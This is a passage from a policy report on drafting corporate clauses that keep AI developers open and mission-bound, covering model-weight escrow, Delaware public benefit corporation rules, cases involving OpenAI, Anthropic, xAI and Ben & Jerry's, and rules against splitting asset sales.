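Competition authorities are the closest thing to an outside approver. In October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department had asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department routinely asks about large mergers, and its questions may not lead to any action. No European, British or Chinese authority appears to have announced a review. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face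 Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the deal still needed regulatory clearance.

While Nvidia needs clearance, an authority can demand a legally enforceable version of the pledge. noze notes that authorities usually ask for interoperability and non-discriminatory access in deals of this kind. Those terms would help rival chipmakers, but officials have little reason under competition law to protect interests such as cheap access for universities.

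### The KDE Free Qt agreement

A drafter can also leave the company free to close its technology but make closing very expensive. Qt is a toolkit that programmers use to build windows, buttons and menus. In the 1990s the volunteers behind KDE, a free desktop for Linux, built their work on it, although a Norwegian company, Trolltech, owned the code. In 1998 the two sides set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation. Their agreement, which they have since updated, works as follows:

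1. The company gives the foundation a right to publish Qt, which the foundation cannot use while the company keeps its promise.
2. The company must keep releasing a free edition under agreed open-source licences. It can sell a new version first, but has to release the free one within 12 months.
3. If the company stops, the foundation's board decides whether to act. KDE and the company each appoint two of the four members, and KDE has the deciding vote in a tie.
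4. The foundation may then publish Qt under a permissive licence in the style of BSD, which lets anyone use the code in commercial products without paying or sharing their own code.

The last step is the deterrent, because Qt's owner earns money from customers who pay to avoid the conditions attached to the free edition. If the foundation published the code on permissive terms, many of those customers would have no reason to pay. The foundation does not need to prove its losses or ask a court to force a release.

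The agreement has outlasted several owners, including Nokia, and the foundation has apparently never had to use its right. The 12-month allowance is a weak point. In April 2020 a KDE representative reported that the company was considering limiting all new releases to paying customers for the first 12 months. The company said this did not reflect its plans, but the agreement would probably have allowed it.

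### Could a foundation do the same with model weights?

Qt's source code is already public, so its foundation needs only permission to relicense it. A foundation that wanted to publish a withheld AI model would also need the model file, and the only copies would be on the company's servers. If the company merely promised to hand over the file, it could stall for months, or delete the model and train a slightly different one.

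An escrow agent, a neutral firm that holds property until an agreed event, could keep a copy of the model, as such firms already do with source code. Storage would be easy, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Protecting it would be much harder, because every extra copy gives thieves another target. The agent could keep the model offline in encrypted form and split the key among five people, so that any three could unlock it. Two dishonest keyholders could not open the file, and if two went missing, the other three still could.

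Someone would also have to check that the company had deposited the right model. Before the agent sealed each deposit, an evaluator could run the model and compare its answers with those of the paid service. The deposit should include the software needed to run the model. The company should also grant the licence in advance, to take effect if it breaks its promise, because otherwise the foundation could have a working model but no right to publish it.

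The penalty might also be too severe. Publishing a lab's best model could destroy most of its income, so the lab would fight every attempt to use the right, and a mistaken release could not be undone. A milder agreement could let the Foundation publish only the previous generation, so if Tarn had kept its two latest models private, the Foundation could release the older one. That would still hurt Tarn's sales, but outsiders would be more likely to have comparable models already, so the release would add less danger. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have accepted either version.

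### When openness is dangerous

A duty to stay open could oblige a company to publish a model that helps amateurs build a biological weapon. Skilled users can often remove a published model's safeguards by training the model a little further. Any duty to publish therefore needs a safety exception, and it is hard to settle who should decide when that exception applies.

The company knows its model best and can act the same day. But withholding weights also protects its sales, so a board can usually find a safety reason for a decision that makes money, and the directors may sincerely believe it. The staged release of GPT-2 could have been an honest precaution, but outsiders had no agreed standard for judging it.

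An independent foundation with no shares in the company gains nothing from closing the technology. But it may know little about biology or hacking, and people who joined it to defend public access may be slow to believe that access is dangerous.

An outside evaluator, such as a government testing institute, can measure what a model does, but testing cannot settle whether the benefits of publishing it outweigh the harm. The evaluator should therefore answer only the narrower question of how much risk publication would add. If a model gives detailed help with hacking but criminals can already download one that is just as good, withholding it achieves little. Evaluators can still be wrong, particularly about dangers for which nobody has written a test, and they may become lenient towards developers that pay them.

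The company, the evaluator and the foundation can share the decision. The company could withhold a model at once for a short period while the evaluator reported on the added risk. If the evaluator found a serious danger, the weights would stay private for as long as that finding stood. Otherwise the company would have to publish the weights, stop selling access, or persuade the foundation to allow a closed service. No one could force the company to publish, but a company short of money might choose to publish a model it still had doubts about. The foundation should therefore be ready to approve a closed service when those doubts are reasonable.

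### A weak clause and its repair

The drafting below is illustrative. The numbers are placeholders, and founders would need a lawyer to adapt the text. Suppose Tarn's certificate contained this sentence:

> The Company shall keep its technology open and shall not close it without the Foundation's approval, unless the Company considers that safety so requires.

Tarn could leave its four old models online, sell the fifth only as a service, and claim that its technology is still open. It could also publish the fifth model under a licence that bars any organisation with more than fifty employees from using it without payment, and call that licence "open", because the clause does not define the word. Or the directors could record in the minutes that publication might help criminals. The words "the Company considers" make the directors' opinion decisive, so the Foundation would probably have to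 show that they did not honestly hold it.

A repaired clause replaces "open" and "close" with events that an outsider can check:

> 1. Without the Foundation's prior written approval, neither the Company nor any entity it controls may:
>
> (a) supply a Covered Model to customers more than 180 days after first doing so, unless it has published the Complete Model under the Reference Licence;
>
> (b) remove a published Complete Model from free public download within ten years of publication;
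>
> (c) publish a Covered Model on terms that withhold any permission contained in the Reference Licence; or
>
> (d) publish, as a Complete Model, a version that scores more than two percentage points below the version supplied to customers on any test chosen by the Evaluator.
>
> 2. "Covered Model" means any AI model, including a new version of an existing one, that the Company or an entity it controls has trained or modified and supplies to customers. "Complete Model" means a Covered Model's weights and all software and tools needed to provide the functions that customers receive. "Reference Licence" means the Apache License, Version 2.0, as attached.
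>
> 3. Paragraphs 1(a) and 1(b) do not apply:
>
> (a) for 90 days, once for each Covered Model, after the Company notifies the Foundation and the Evaluator that publication may cause serious harm; or
>
> (b) while a finding by the Evaluator is in force that publication would materially increase the risk of a harm listed in the Schedule, compared with models already available to the public.
>
> 4. A finding lapses after twelve months unless the Evaluator renews it. The Foundation appoints the Evaluator and pays it from a fund to which the Company contributes a fixed annual sum.

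Under paragraph 1(a) Tarn can sell its fifth model exclusively for six months, but then it must publish the model or ask the Foundation. The fifty-employee licence breaches paragraph 1(c), because Apache allows use by organisations of any size. The directors can still raise a safety concern immediately, but it gains them only 90 days unless the evaluator agrees. The word "once" stops them from sending a new notice every three months. The evaluator chooses the tests so that Tarn cannot tune its public version to a list it already knows.

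The clause does not cover models that Tarn uses only internally, so Tarn could keep its most capable system for its own research and publish only the models it sells. It could also avoid the clause by having a partner it does not control train the model. Founders may still find the clause too strict. Investors may refuse to fund expensive training if Tarn must give away the result after six months, and without funding Tarn would have no new models to publish. Lengthening the period to a year would make it easier to raise money, but the public would get older models in a field where models become outdated quickly.

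## Wording the protection of a public mission

A company can abandon its mission without doing anything in particular on any one day, whereas it publishes a model on a date that outsiders can check. Drafters can still protect much of the mission if they separate four ways in which it can weaken. The company can amend the mission's text. It can give up PBC status, which ends the directors' duty to weigh that text against profit. It can cut back the policies that carry out the mission, such as a promise to test models before release. Or it can leave every document unchanged and behave differently.

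| How the mission weakens | Is there a dated event? | What a clause can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company amends the text | Yes, a public filing with the state | Require approval for any change |
| The company gives up PBC status | Yes, also a filing | Require approval, including for a merger with the same result |
| The company cuts back its policies | Usually, if it publishes them | Require approval for loosening named policies |
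| The company's practice changes | Often none | Require published figures, and tie a veto to them |

### Changes to the text

American nonprofits describe their mission each year in a public tax return, Form 990. Gioino (2026) compared OpenAI's nine returns for 2016 to 2024 in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The article prints six versions, so it shows five changes, not six. The earliest version included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which OpenAI dropped in its 2018 return. In 2021 the mission became building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity. The mission statement in the 2024 return, which became public in November 2025, is a single sentence: "OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

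Most of the criticism concerned the loss of the word "safely". It appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, but every earlier version had mentioned "safe" AI technology in some form. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal.

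A director could fairly read safety into the new sentence, since a dangerous system would hardly benefit everyone. Delaware's Attorney General reads it that way in a press release, which describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology" (Delaware News, 2025). But that is the state's paraphrase, and a director who preferred a narrower reading could point out that OpenAI had removed the explicit reference to safety.

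The 2024 return also omits the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had appeared since 2016. This omission received less attention, though its meaning is harder to infer from the new sentence. The new wording is arguably stronger in another respect. Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI's duty is to ensure that humanity benefits from artificial general intelligence whether or not OpenAI builds it, whereas the returns for 2021 to 2023 had defined the mission as building the technology. The edit therefore removed two restraints but widened the duty, so the new wording is hard to classify as weaker or stronger.

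OpenAI needed no outside approval for these edits because a tax return only describes the mission. The binding text is in the company's certificate, where the Foundation has an approval right over Article III, and the campaign knows of no amendment to it since the restructuring. A careful drafter would add that descriptions of the mission in other documents do not affect its meaning. Otherwise, the company's lawyers might later cite years of looser summaries as evidence of what the certificate meant.

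Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read copies of Anthropic's certificates that Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. The binding text of the 2021 certificate committed the company to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 uses "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. The new phrase is vaguer, and a company could defend nearly any product as good for humanity in the long run. It also puts more emphasis on distant risks, which the founders cared about most. Whether the change weakened the commitment is debatable.

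### Leaving PBC status

A Delaware company stops being a PBC by removing the public benefit from its certificate, or by merging into an ordinary company. Until 2020 the law made this fairly hard. Section 363(c) of the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock to delete or amend the public benefit clause. It required the same vote for a merger that gave stockholders shares in a company that was not a PBC and did not have the same public benefit terms.

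The legislature repealed that rule in 2020. A company can now stop being a PBC by ordinary majority vote unless its certificate sets a higher threshold, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' client notes. What remains of section 363 of the Delaware Code bars only mergers between nonprofit corporations and PBCs.

Lawmakers were mainly thinking about companies that wanted to become public benefit corporations (PBCs). The law firm WSGR traces how the required vote fell from 90% of every class of stock in 2013 to two-thirds in 2015 and a majority in 2020. The 2020 change also made it easier to stop being a PBC. A founder with 40% of the votes could once have blocked an exit alone, and now needs allies with another 10%. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would have been enough to block an exit under the old rule, but not to approve one, which took two-thirds. Under the current default,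 they could approve an exit without any other stockholder once the board had proposed it. Founders who want a two-thirds rule should write the number into the certificate, since the legislature can change the statute again.

Even a high voting threshold does little if all the voters have the same interest, as the history of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests. xAI was a Nevada corporation. Under the *Benefit Corporations* chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a company can end its benefit status only if two-thirds of every class of shares approve, including classes that normally have no vote, and its articles cannot lower that threshold. The rule Delaware repealed in 2020 was less strict because it counted only voting stock.

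xAI left anyway. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of an index in which that nonprofit grades AI developers on safety, xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after its incorporation, and ended that status in May 2024. If it followed the law, its shareholders approved by the required margin, and they had no obvious reason to refuse. xAI's stated purpose was also an empty one. It promised "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which is almost word for word the purpose that Nevada gives every benefit corporation.

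For about a year, hardly anyone noticed that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. The index reports that xAI kept describing itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in its litigation against OpenAI from November 2024 until at least May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (July 2025) still listed it as one. LASST, the legal nonprofit that helped to organise Not For Private Gain, found the change by reading xAI's corporate filings. In May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become part of SpaceX (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*).

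An outside approver would have solved both problems, because xAI would have had to ask someone who held no shares, and that person would have known at once if it had not asked.

### Cutting back the policies

A one-sentence mission has little effect until somebody writes down what the company will do to carry it out. AI developers mostly do this in safety policies, which they can usually change without outside approval.

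Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards the company must have to the capabilities of its models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and it promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. It argued that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones could set the pace.

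Under the version then in force, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes to it, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could advise on a change but not block it. If they objected, their remedy was to replace directors they had elected, after the new policy had taken effect.

OpenAI's critics have a similar complaint about its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which omits the older Preparedness Framework's promise to stop development at critical capability. The campaign Not For Private Gain lists other cutbacks. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of its safeguards, whereas under the newer framework OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework also makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for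 judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, which the campaign says the newer framework does not do.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered this comparison point by point. But the older framework remains in effect, and the campaign acknowledges that OpenAI paused some training and evaluation when its Astra model approached critical capability in cybersecurity. If OpenAI follows both documents, adding the looser one has not weakened its promises.

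The campaign has better evidence that the older framework is out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year but had not changed it since April 2025, though it may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged. The framework contains no safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then designated Astra as critical in cybersecurity before adding any. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. The campaign welcomed the announcement but considered it late.

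A veto over amendments to the Preparedness Framework would not have applied to any of this, because OpenAI never amended the framework. The company wrote a second document and missed a deadline in the first. A clause therefore has to cover both new documents on the same subject and missed deadlines.

The 2025 restructuring had already removed something more important, the nonprofit's authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI had once promised that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had also excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it at all. Neither arrangement survived, even though the company adopted the nonprofit's mission unchanged. Founders who want to keep such an arrangement should name it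 on the list of reserved matters, because a veto over the mission's wording will not preserve it.

### When only the practice changes

A long-running attempt to protect a mission from an owner's everyday decisions began in 2000, when Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its political campaigns, for $326 million. The merger agreement kept a separate, mostly independent board within the company and gave it "primary responsibility" for preserving and enhancing the objectives of the company's historical social mission, and for protecting the essential elements of the brand. Unilever had primary responsibility for financial and operational matters, and for everything else the agreement did not give to the board.

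A single decision can be both a mission matter and an operational one. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who intended to go on selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued because it believed that deciding where to sell was part of the social mission, while Unilever considered it an operational matter. Both readings fit the agreement. In August a federal judge in New York declined to block the deal because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December without a ruling on who was right.

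The board sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had breached the settlement by stopping Ben & Jerry's from publicly supporting Palestinian refugees and a ceasefire in Gaza. It later added that Unilever had blocked a post about Donald Trump's inauguration and had removed the chief executive, David Stever, because of his commitment to the social mission. Unilever rejected the claims. Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, resigned in September 2025 and said Ben & Jerry's had lost its independence.

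In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over the dispute. New governance rules, including a nine-year limit on directors' terms, then forced out the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. At the end of 2025, twenty-five years after the merger, no court had decided what the "social mission" covered.

Drafters who divide authority between an approver and an owner therefore need a rule for decisions that fall on both sides, such as requiring the approver's consent whenever it is unclear whether consent is needed. They should also protect the approver's membership as carefully as its powers, because whoever can change the eligibility rules can replace approvers who refuse consent. OpenAI's structure has a mild form of this problem. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors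 of the for-profit company, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation's 26% counts towards the total, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree, which is difficult but possible.

When no document changes, regular reporting is the approver's best hope. Section 366 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and its results. The certificate can also require the company to report more often, make the report public, and have a third party certify it. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to publish a report every year, and its first was due soon after Not For Private Gain published an assessment in September 2026. The campaign asked for specific numbers on the support OpenAI gives the SSC, to allow comparison from year to year. Companies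 that choose their own measures tend to choose flattering ones, so founders should specify in advance at least some of the figures to be reported.

### Which changes count as weakening

The drafter must decide which changes to texts and policies need approval. A rule covering any change is the simplest and avoids arguments about its meaning, but it makes the company ask permission even to fix a typo or adopt a stricter test. A rule limited to material changes avoids trivial requests, but it lets the company decide first whether a change is material, and its managers will usually decide that it isn't. A third approach has an independent reviewer judge whether the new text is weaker. This suits changes that strengthen a text in some ways and weaken it in others, as OpenAI's 2024 edit did, but the result depends on the reviewer's opinions. Under a loosening rule, the company may tighten a policy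 freely but needs approval to relax it.

The table applies these rules to changes already described and to one simple improvement, as if each had been made to a protected text.

| Change | Any change | Material change | Reviewer finds it weaker | Loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new statement of its public benefit | Approval needed | Disputable | Probably not | No clear answer |
| OpenAI's mission statement for 2024 | Approval needed | Probably needed | Depends on the reviewer | Needed, if mixed changes count |
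| Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment | Approval needed | Needed | Probably, unless the reviewer accepts Anthropic's argument | Needed |
| Testing models twice as often | Approval needed | Possibly needed | No | Not needed |

The loosening rule works well for policies because most of their commitments have an obvious direction, but it needs a way to handle mixed changes. Suppose Tarn's safety policy requires tests every six months and gives outside testers twenty days with each model. Tarn proposes to test every three months and give the testers ten days. It will argue that the package is stricter overall, and settling that requires deciding how many days of outside testing an extra test is worth. A drafter can avoid the question by treating a change as tightening only if every commitment stays at least as strict. Tarn could then introduce the quarterly tests at once, but would need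 approval for the shorter access.

This rule may discourage managers from trying strict measures, because they could never withdraw one without permission. A time-limited trial reduces this problem by letting the company test a stricter measure for a year and return to the old one if it doesn't work.

The best rule for the mission and PBC status is probably to require approval for any change. The text is short and companies rarely need to amend it, so the approver will get few trivial requests. The rule also means nobody has to decide whether "long term benefit" is weaker than "cultural, social and technological improvement".

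### A weak clause and its repair

Suppose Tarn's founders had written only this:

> The Company shall not materially weaken its mission without the Foundation's approval.

Tarn's board could replace "cheap access for hospitals and universities" with "broad access for society" and record that it considered the change immaterial. It could give up PBC status on the ground that the mission's wording was unchanged. It could rewrite the safety policy, which is not part of the mission, or double prices for hospitals without changing any text.

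The following version, again only illustrative, deals with each of these routes. The Evaluator is the independent body that the Foundation appoints under the openness clause.

> 1. Without the Foundation's prior written approval, the Company may not, by amendment, merger, conversion or otherwise:
>
> (a) change Article III, which contains the Mission, or this Article;
>
> (b) cease to be a public benefit corporation; or
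>
> (c) put a Loosening Change into effect.
>
> 2. "Protected Policy" means the Safety Policy and the Access Policy, as attached. "Loosening Change" means any change to a Protected Policy, unless the Evaluator certifies that every commitment in the policy remains at least as strict. Adopting another document that permits what a Protected Policy forbids counts as a change to that policy.
>
> 3. The Company may mark a stricter commitment as a trial of up to twelve months. When the trial ends, the earlier commitment applies again without the Foundation's approval.
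>
> 4. If the Company misses a deadline in a Protected Policy by more than 30 days, it may not release a new model until it has done what was due or the Foundation has approved a later date.
>
> 5. Each year the Company shall publish the average price that hospitals and universities pay, as a percentage of the average price that other customers pay for the same service. The Evaluator shall check the percentage. While the percentage exceeds 40%, the Company may not raise any price for hospitals or universities without the Foundation's prior written approval.

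Under paragraph 2, the Evaluator only compares two texts, commitment by commitment. The Foundation decides whether a looser policy is wise, and could have accepted an argument like Anthropic's if it found it convincing. Paragraph 4 would have applied to a framework that a company promised to complete before a model reached critical capability but did not.

Paragraph 5 covers only one part of Tarn's practice. If other customers pay an average of $10 for a given amount of use, Tarn can charge hospitals up to $4 without asking anyone, even if it used to charge them $1. It could also withhold its newest model from hospitals, and the published percentage would not show it. Founders could add more figures, but each one would need checking, and managers would learn to meet the targets while neglecting whatever nobody measured. If the Foundation has the power to appoint directors, that power is a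 better protection against such changes.

A certificate can refer to separate policies in this way because section 102(d) of Delaware's statute allows its provisions to depend on outside facts, as long as the certificate clearly explains how those facts affect the provisions. Founders should keep a dated copy of each policy with the certificate so that nobody can later dispute what the policy originally said.

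### Whether a protected mission can adapt

Critics of such clauses object that nobody can foresee what a mission should contain twenty years later, especially in AI. OpenAI's founders put a promise about open-source technology into their 2015 certificate, and many people who care about safety now think publishing the most capable models would be a mistake. A company that could not change that promise might have to break it or cause harm.

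The clause still lets Tarn change its mission once the Foundation agrees, and approvers do sometimes agree, as the Reuters Trustees did when they relaxed their ownership rule. At OpenAI, the 21 days' notice that the Foundation must give the attorneys general also covers a change of mission, so an official can object to a change that mainly suits investors.

The objection is stronger when the approver's ideas are out of date, or when it refuses a change out of caution because nobody will blame it for keeping the old text. Founders can reduce this risk by putting only the purpose in the mission and leaving the methods to the policies. "Cheap access for hospitals and universities" could remain sensible for decades, whereas a promise to publish weights under a particular licence might be outdated within five years. Founders can also require the Foundation and the board to review the mission together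 every five years, so that changes can be considered when no deal depends on them.

Some founders may prefer to write flexibility into the text. The Ben & Jerry's agreement did this by protecting the mission's objectives "as they may evolve from time to time", but it did not specify who would decide when they had evolved. If it had expressly given the independent board that decision, Unilever would have had a weaker case for treating political statements as its own business, though it might also have paid less for the company.

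## Stopping split and disguised transactions

A company can avoid seeking approval even for a sale, which should be the easiest kind of decision to reserve because it leaves a signed agreement and a closing date. It can split a large sale into several small ones, or reach the same result through a legal form that the clause doesn't mention. Drafters address this with anti-splitting rules, which count related transactions as one, and substance-over-form rules, which cover any transaction with the same effect, whatever its legal form.

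### Thresholds and time windows

A materiality threshold is the size above which a transaction needs approval. It lets Tarn sell an old server without asking the Foundation, but managers can then avoid approval by splitting a large transaction into parts that fall below the threshold. Lawyers therefore usually apply the threshold to "one transaction or a series of related transactions". That phrase doesn't define "related", and most disputes are about what it means.

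Suppose Tarn's assets have grown to $200 billion, and its certificate requires approval for any disposal worth more than 5% of its assets, which is now $10 billion. A cloud company wants exclusive rights to four of Tarn's older models for $16 billion in total. A single licence would need approval, so Tarn grants four licences of $4 billion each. The table shows when Tarn would have to seek approval under four versions of the rule, for two timetables.

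| Deals that the rule adds together | Licences in months 0, 4, 9 and 14 | Licences in months 0, 7, 14 and 21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never; each is worth $4 billion | Never |
| All within 6 months | Never; no more than two fall together ($8 billion) | Never; no two fall together |
| All within 12 months | In month 9, when the total reaches $12 billion | Never; no more than two fall together ($8 billion) |
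| All with the same buyer or under the same plan | In month 9 | In month 14, when the total reaches $12 billion |

Lengthening the window doesn't solve the problem. A 24-month window would cover the licences in months 0, 7 and 14, but Tarn could avoid it by leaving thirteen months between deals. Any window limits the rate of disposals but not the total. With a limit of 5% in any 12 months, Tarn could dispose of nearly half its present assets in ten years without asking anyone.

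Counting every deal with the same buyer removes the incentive to wait. But the cloud company could sign through four sister companies, so the rule also has to count deals with a buyer's affiliates and anyone acting with it. If Tarn spreads the licences among unrelated buyers, only the common-plan test applies, and a common plan is hard to prove.

Any rule of this kind also takes effect late. By the time Tarn has to ask about its third licence, the buyer already holds rights worth $8 billion, which the Foundation cannot recall. If Tarn had to report every exclusive licence when signing it, the Foundation could at least see a series forming.

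### What the percentage measures

Book values, the amounts recorded in a company's accounts, are the simplest figures to check, but they work badly for AI. American accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so a model that a company trained itself may appear in the accounts at little or no value.

Anthropic's accounts show how large the gap can be between a company's valuation and the assets on its balance sheet. Its biggest expense in the first half of 2026 was computing and infrastructure, at $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. When the company published its prospectus in October, people familiar with the offering expected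 a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The cash and investments equal 7% to 9% of that. Investors were mostly paying for things that a balance sheet barely records, such as models, customers and staff.

Tarn's clause should use market value for both the asset being sold and Tarn's total assets. If it used book value for both, Tarn could sell its newest model for $20 billion and report the disposal of an asset worth almost nothing. If it compared the sale price with the $30 billion book value of all Tarn's assets, the 5% threshold would be only $1.5 billion, and fairly ordinary deals would need approval.

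Book value can mislead about older industries too. In the 1970s, UV Industries, an American manufacturing and mining group, owned an electrical business called Federal Pacific Electric. That business made up 44% of the book value of UV's assets but earned 81% of the group's operating profits (Winter, 1982, *Sharon Steel Corporation v. the Chase Manhattan Bank, N.A.*).

The price may not show a deal's full size either. The cloud company could pay Tarn $4 billion for a licence and also supply $7 billion worth of free computing. A sound clause counts everything the buyer gives and refers disputes over its value to an independent valuer.

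The valuation date also matters. If Tarn's value doubled to $400 billion between licences, the 5% threshold would rise to $20 billion, and all four licences together would fall below it. Measuring against the value at the first licence prevents this. If the company's value has since fallen, the later value is better, because the same licences take away a larger share of the company.

Transfers of some assets should need the Foundation's approval whatever the price. The company might sell a copy of its newest model's weights for little money, or give one to an investor for nothing, and the Foundation would still want to be asked.

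### When courts add the steps together

If the clause doesn't define a series, a court has to. Delaware's courts have used the step-transaction doctrine, familiar from tax law, which treats formally separate steps as one transaction when they are closely enough linked. Holland (2011), in *Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company, N.A. v. Liberty Media Corporation*, an opinion of the Delaware Supreme Court, sets out three alternative tests:

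- Under the end result test, the steps count as one if the parties arranged them from the outset as parts of a single transaction.
- Under the interdependence test, they count as one if each would have been fruitless without the others.
- Under the binding-commitment test, they count as one only if, at the first step, a contract already obliged the parties to take the later ones.

Tarn's four licences would probably escape two of these tests, because no contract obliges Tarn to grant the later licences and each model is useful without the others. The end result test depends on evidence that Tarn planned all four from the start, such as a spreadsheet listing them before the first deal, and a well-advised company would avoid creating that evidence.

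Two disputes about bonds show how much the evidence matters. UV's bonds let it pass its debts to a buyer of "all or substantially all" of its assets. In March 1979 its shareholders approved selling the electrical business for $345 million and a plan to sell everything else within 12 months, a deadline UV had for tax reasons. UV sold most of its oil and gas properties for $135 million. In November Sharon Steel bought what remained for $518 million, and claimed that it had bought "all" of UV's assets and could therefore take over its low-interest debt.

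The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. Winter explains that the court compared Sharon Steel's purchase with what UV had owned when its shareholders approved the plan. On that measure Sharon Steel had bought only 51% of the assets by book value, and the judges did not think the question was close. The formal plan was decisive, but Winter accepted that a company may sell businesses one by one in the regular course of its affairs if it has no scheme to liquidate.

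Liberty Media, the cable investor John Malone's holding company, relied on that difference. Its bonds forbade it to transfer substantially all its assets unless the recipient took over the debt. From 2004 it distributed businesses to its stockholders, first its international cable companies (19% of its book value in March 2004), then its stake in Discovery (10%), then its stake in the satellite broadcaster DirecTV (23%). In 2010 it proposed to distribute another 15%, bringing the total to 67%. A lawyer for an anonymous bondholder accused it of a "disaggregation strategy", and Liberty asked a court to rule that the deal was allowed.

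Malone had called the first of these deals "the first shoe to drop", and Liberty's management had told shareholders in 2004 that disaggregation was now a core strategy. The trial judge still found that the four deals were independent decisions. The international business had needed heavy borrowing, Liberty had tried and failed to gain control of Discovery, and the financial crisis had kept it from buying the rest of DirecTV. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that a consistent business strategy was not a plan to strip out the assets. It based its decision on *Sharon Steel* and left open whether New York, whose law governed the bonds, would adopt the three tests.

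The bondholders' trustee had pointed out that the bond terms mentioned a "series of transactions". Holland read this as standard wording that covered only an integrated plan like UV's. He noted that a stricter model clause had been available, which required a company to consider each disposal "together with all prior conveyances, transfers and leases". Drafters should therefore specify which deals to count. A judge might read a negotiated certificate more generously than a standard bond, but founders have no reason to rely on that.

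The same problem arises when Delaware stockholders vote on a sale of substantially all the assets under section 271. Under the *Liberty* approach, as the law firm Morris James (2011) summarized it, a court won't add sales together if each has its own business justification, though the firm thought this answer was probably too simple. Tarn could find a business justification for almost any licence.

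British regulators chose a mechanical rule instead. Under the UK Listing Rules in force since July 2024, a listed company must add a transaction to others it completed in the previous 12 months if they were with the same person or connected persons, involve shares in the same company, or together take it substantially into a new line of business. The company must publish details if the combined deal is at least 25% on any of several measures of its size relative to the company, such as assets or price against market value. Most such deals no longer need a shareholder vote. For dealings with insiders such as large shareholders, the threshold is 5%, also over 12 months. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to prove a plan, but Tarn's licences in months 0, 7, 14 and 21 would not trigger even the 5% version.

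### The same result by another route

Under Delaware's doctrine of independent legal significance, a company that correctly follows one section of the corporate statute does not have to meet the requirements of another section merely because the result is the same. For example, section 242 gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on certificate amendments that would harm it. A merger can rewrite the certificate just as thoroughly, but section 251, which governs mergers, gives the class no separate vote.

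In 1989 the media company Time bought about half of Warner Communications' common stock and then merged a subsidiary into Warner, converting Warner's preferred shares into Time preferred shares. The preferred holders, led by Chris-Craft Industries, had a class vote on any change to Warner's certificate that harmed them, and both sides accepted that the merger harmed them. The Court of Chancery still denied them a vote. It reasoned that the harm came from the conversion of their shares, not from the changes to the certificate, and that drafters who copied the wording of section 242 could not have meant to cover mergers. Another clause gave the preferred holders a limited vote on certain mergers, which suggested that the drafters had considered mergers.

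Nine years later Avatex, a struggling company, created a subsidiary named Xetava and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into it. Xetava would then take the name Avatex, and the only important change would be that the preferred stock had become common stock. In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998), the preferred holders won because their class vote covered any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In a consolidation all the old companies disappear along with their certificates, so the word "consolidation" would have had no purpose unless the clause also covered a certificate that disappeared, as Avatex's would. The court decided the case on this wording and did not consider whether the merger had a real business purpose.

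Veasey then explained to drafters what different wordings cover. A clause that gives a class a vote only on amendments does not cover mergers. Adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives the class a vote on a merger that changes the certificate to the class's disadvantage. A clause that gives the class a vote on any merger is broader still.

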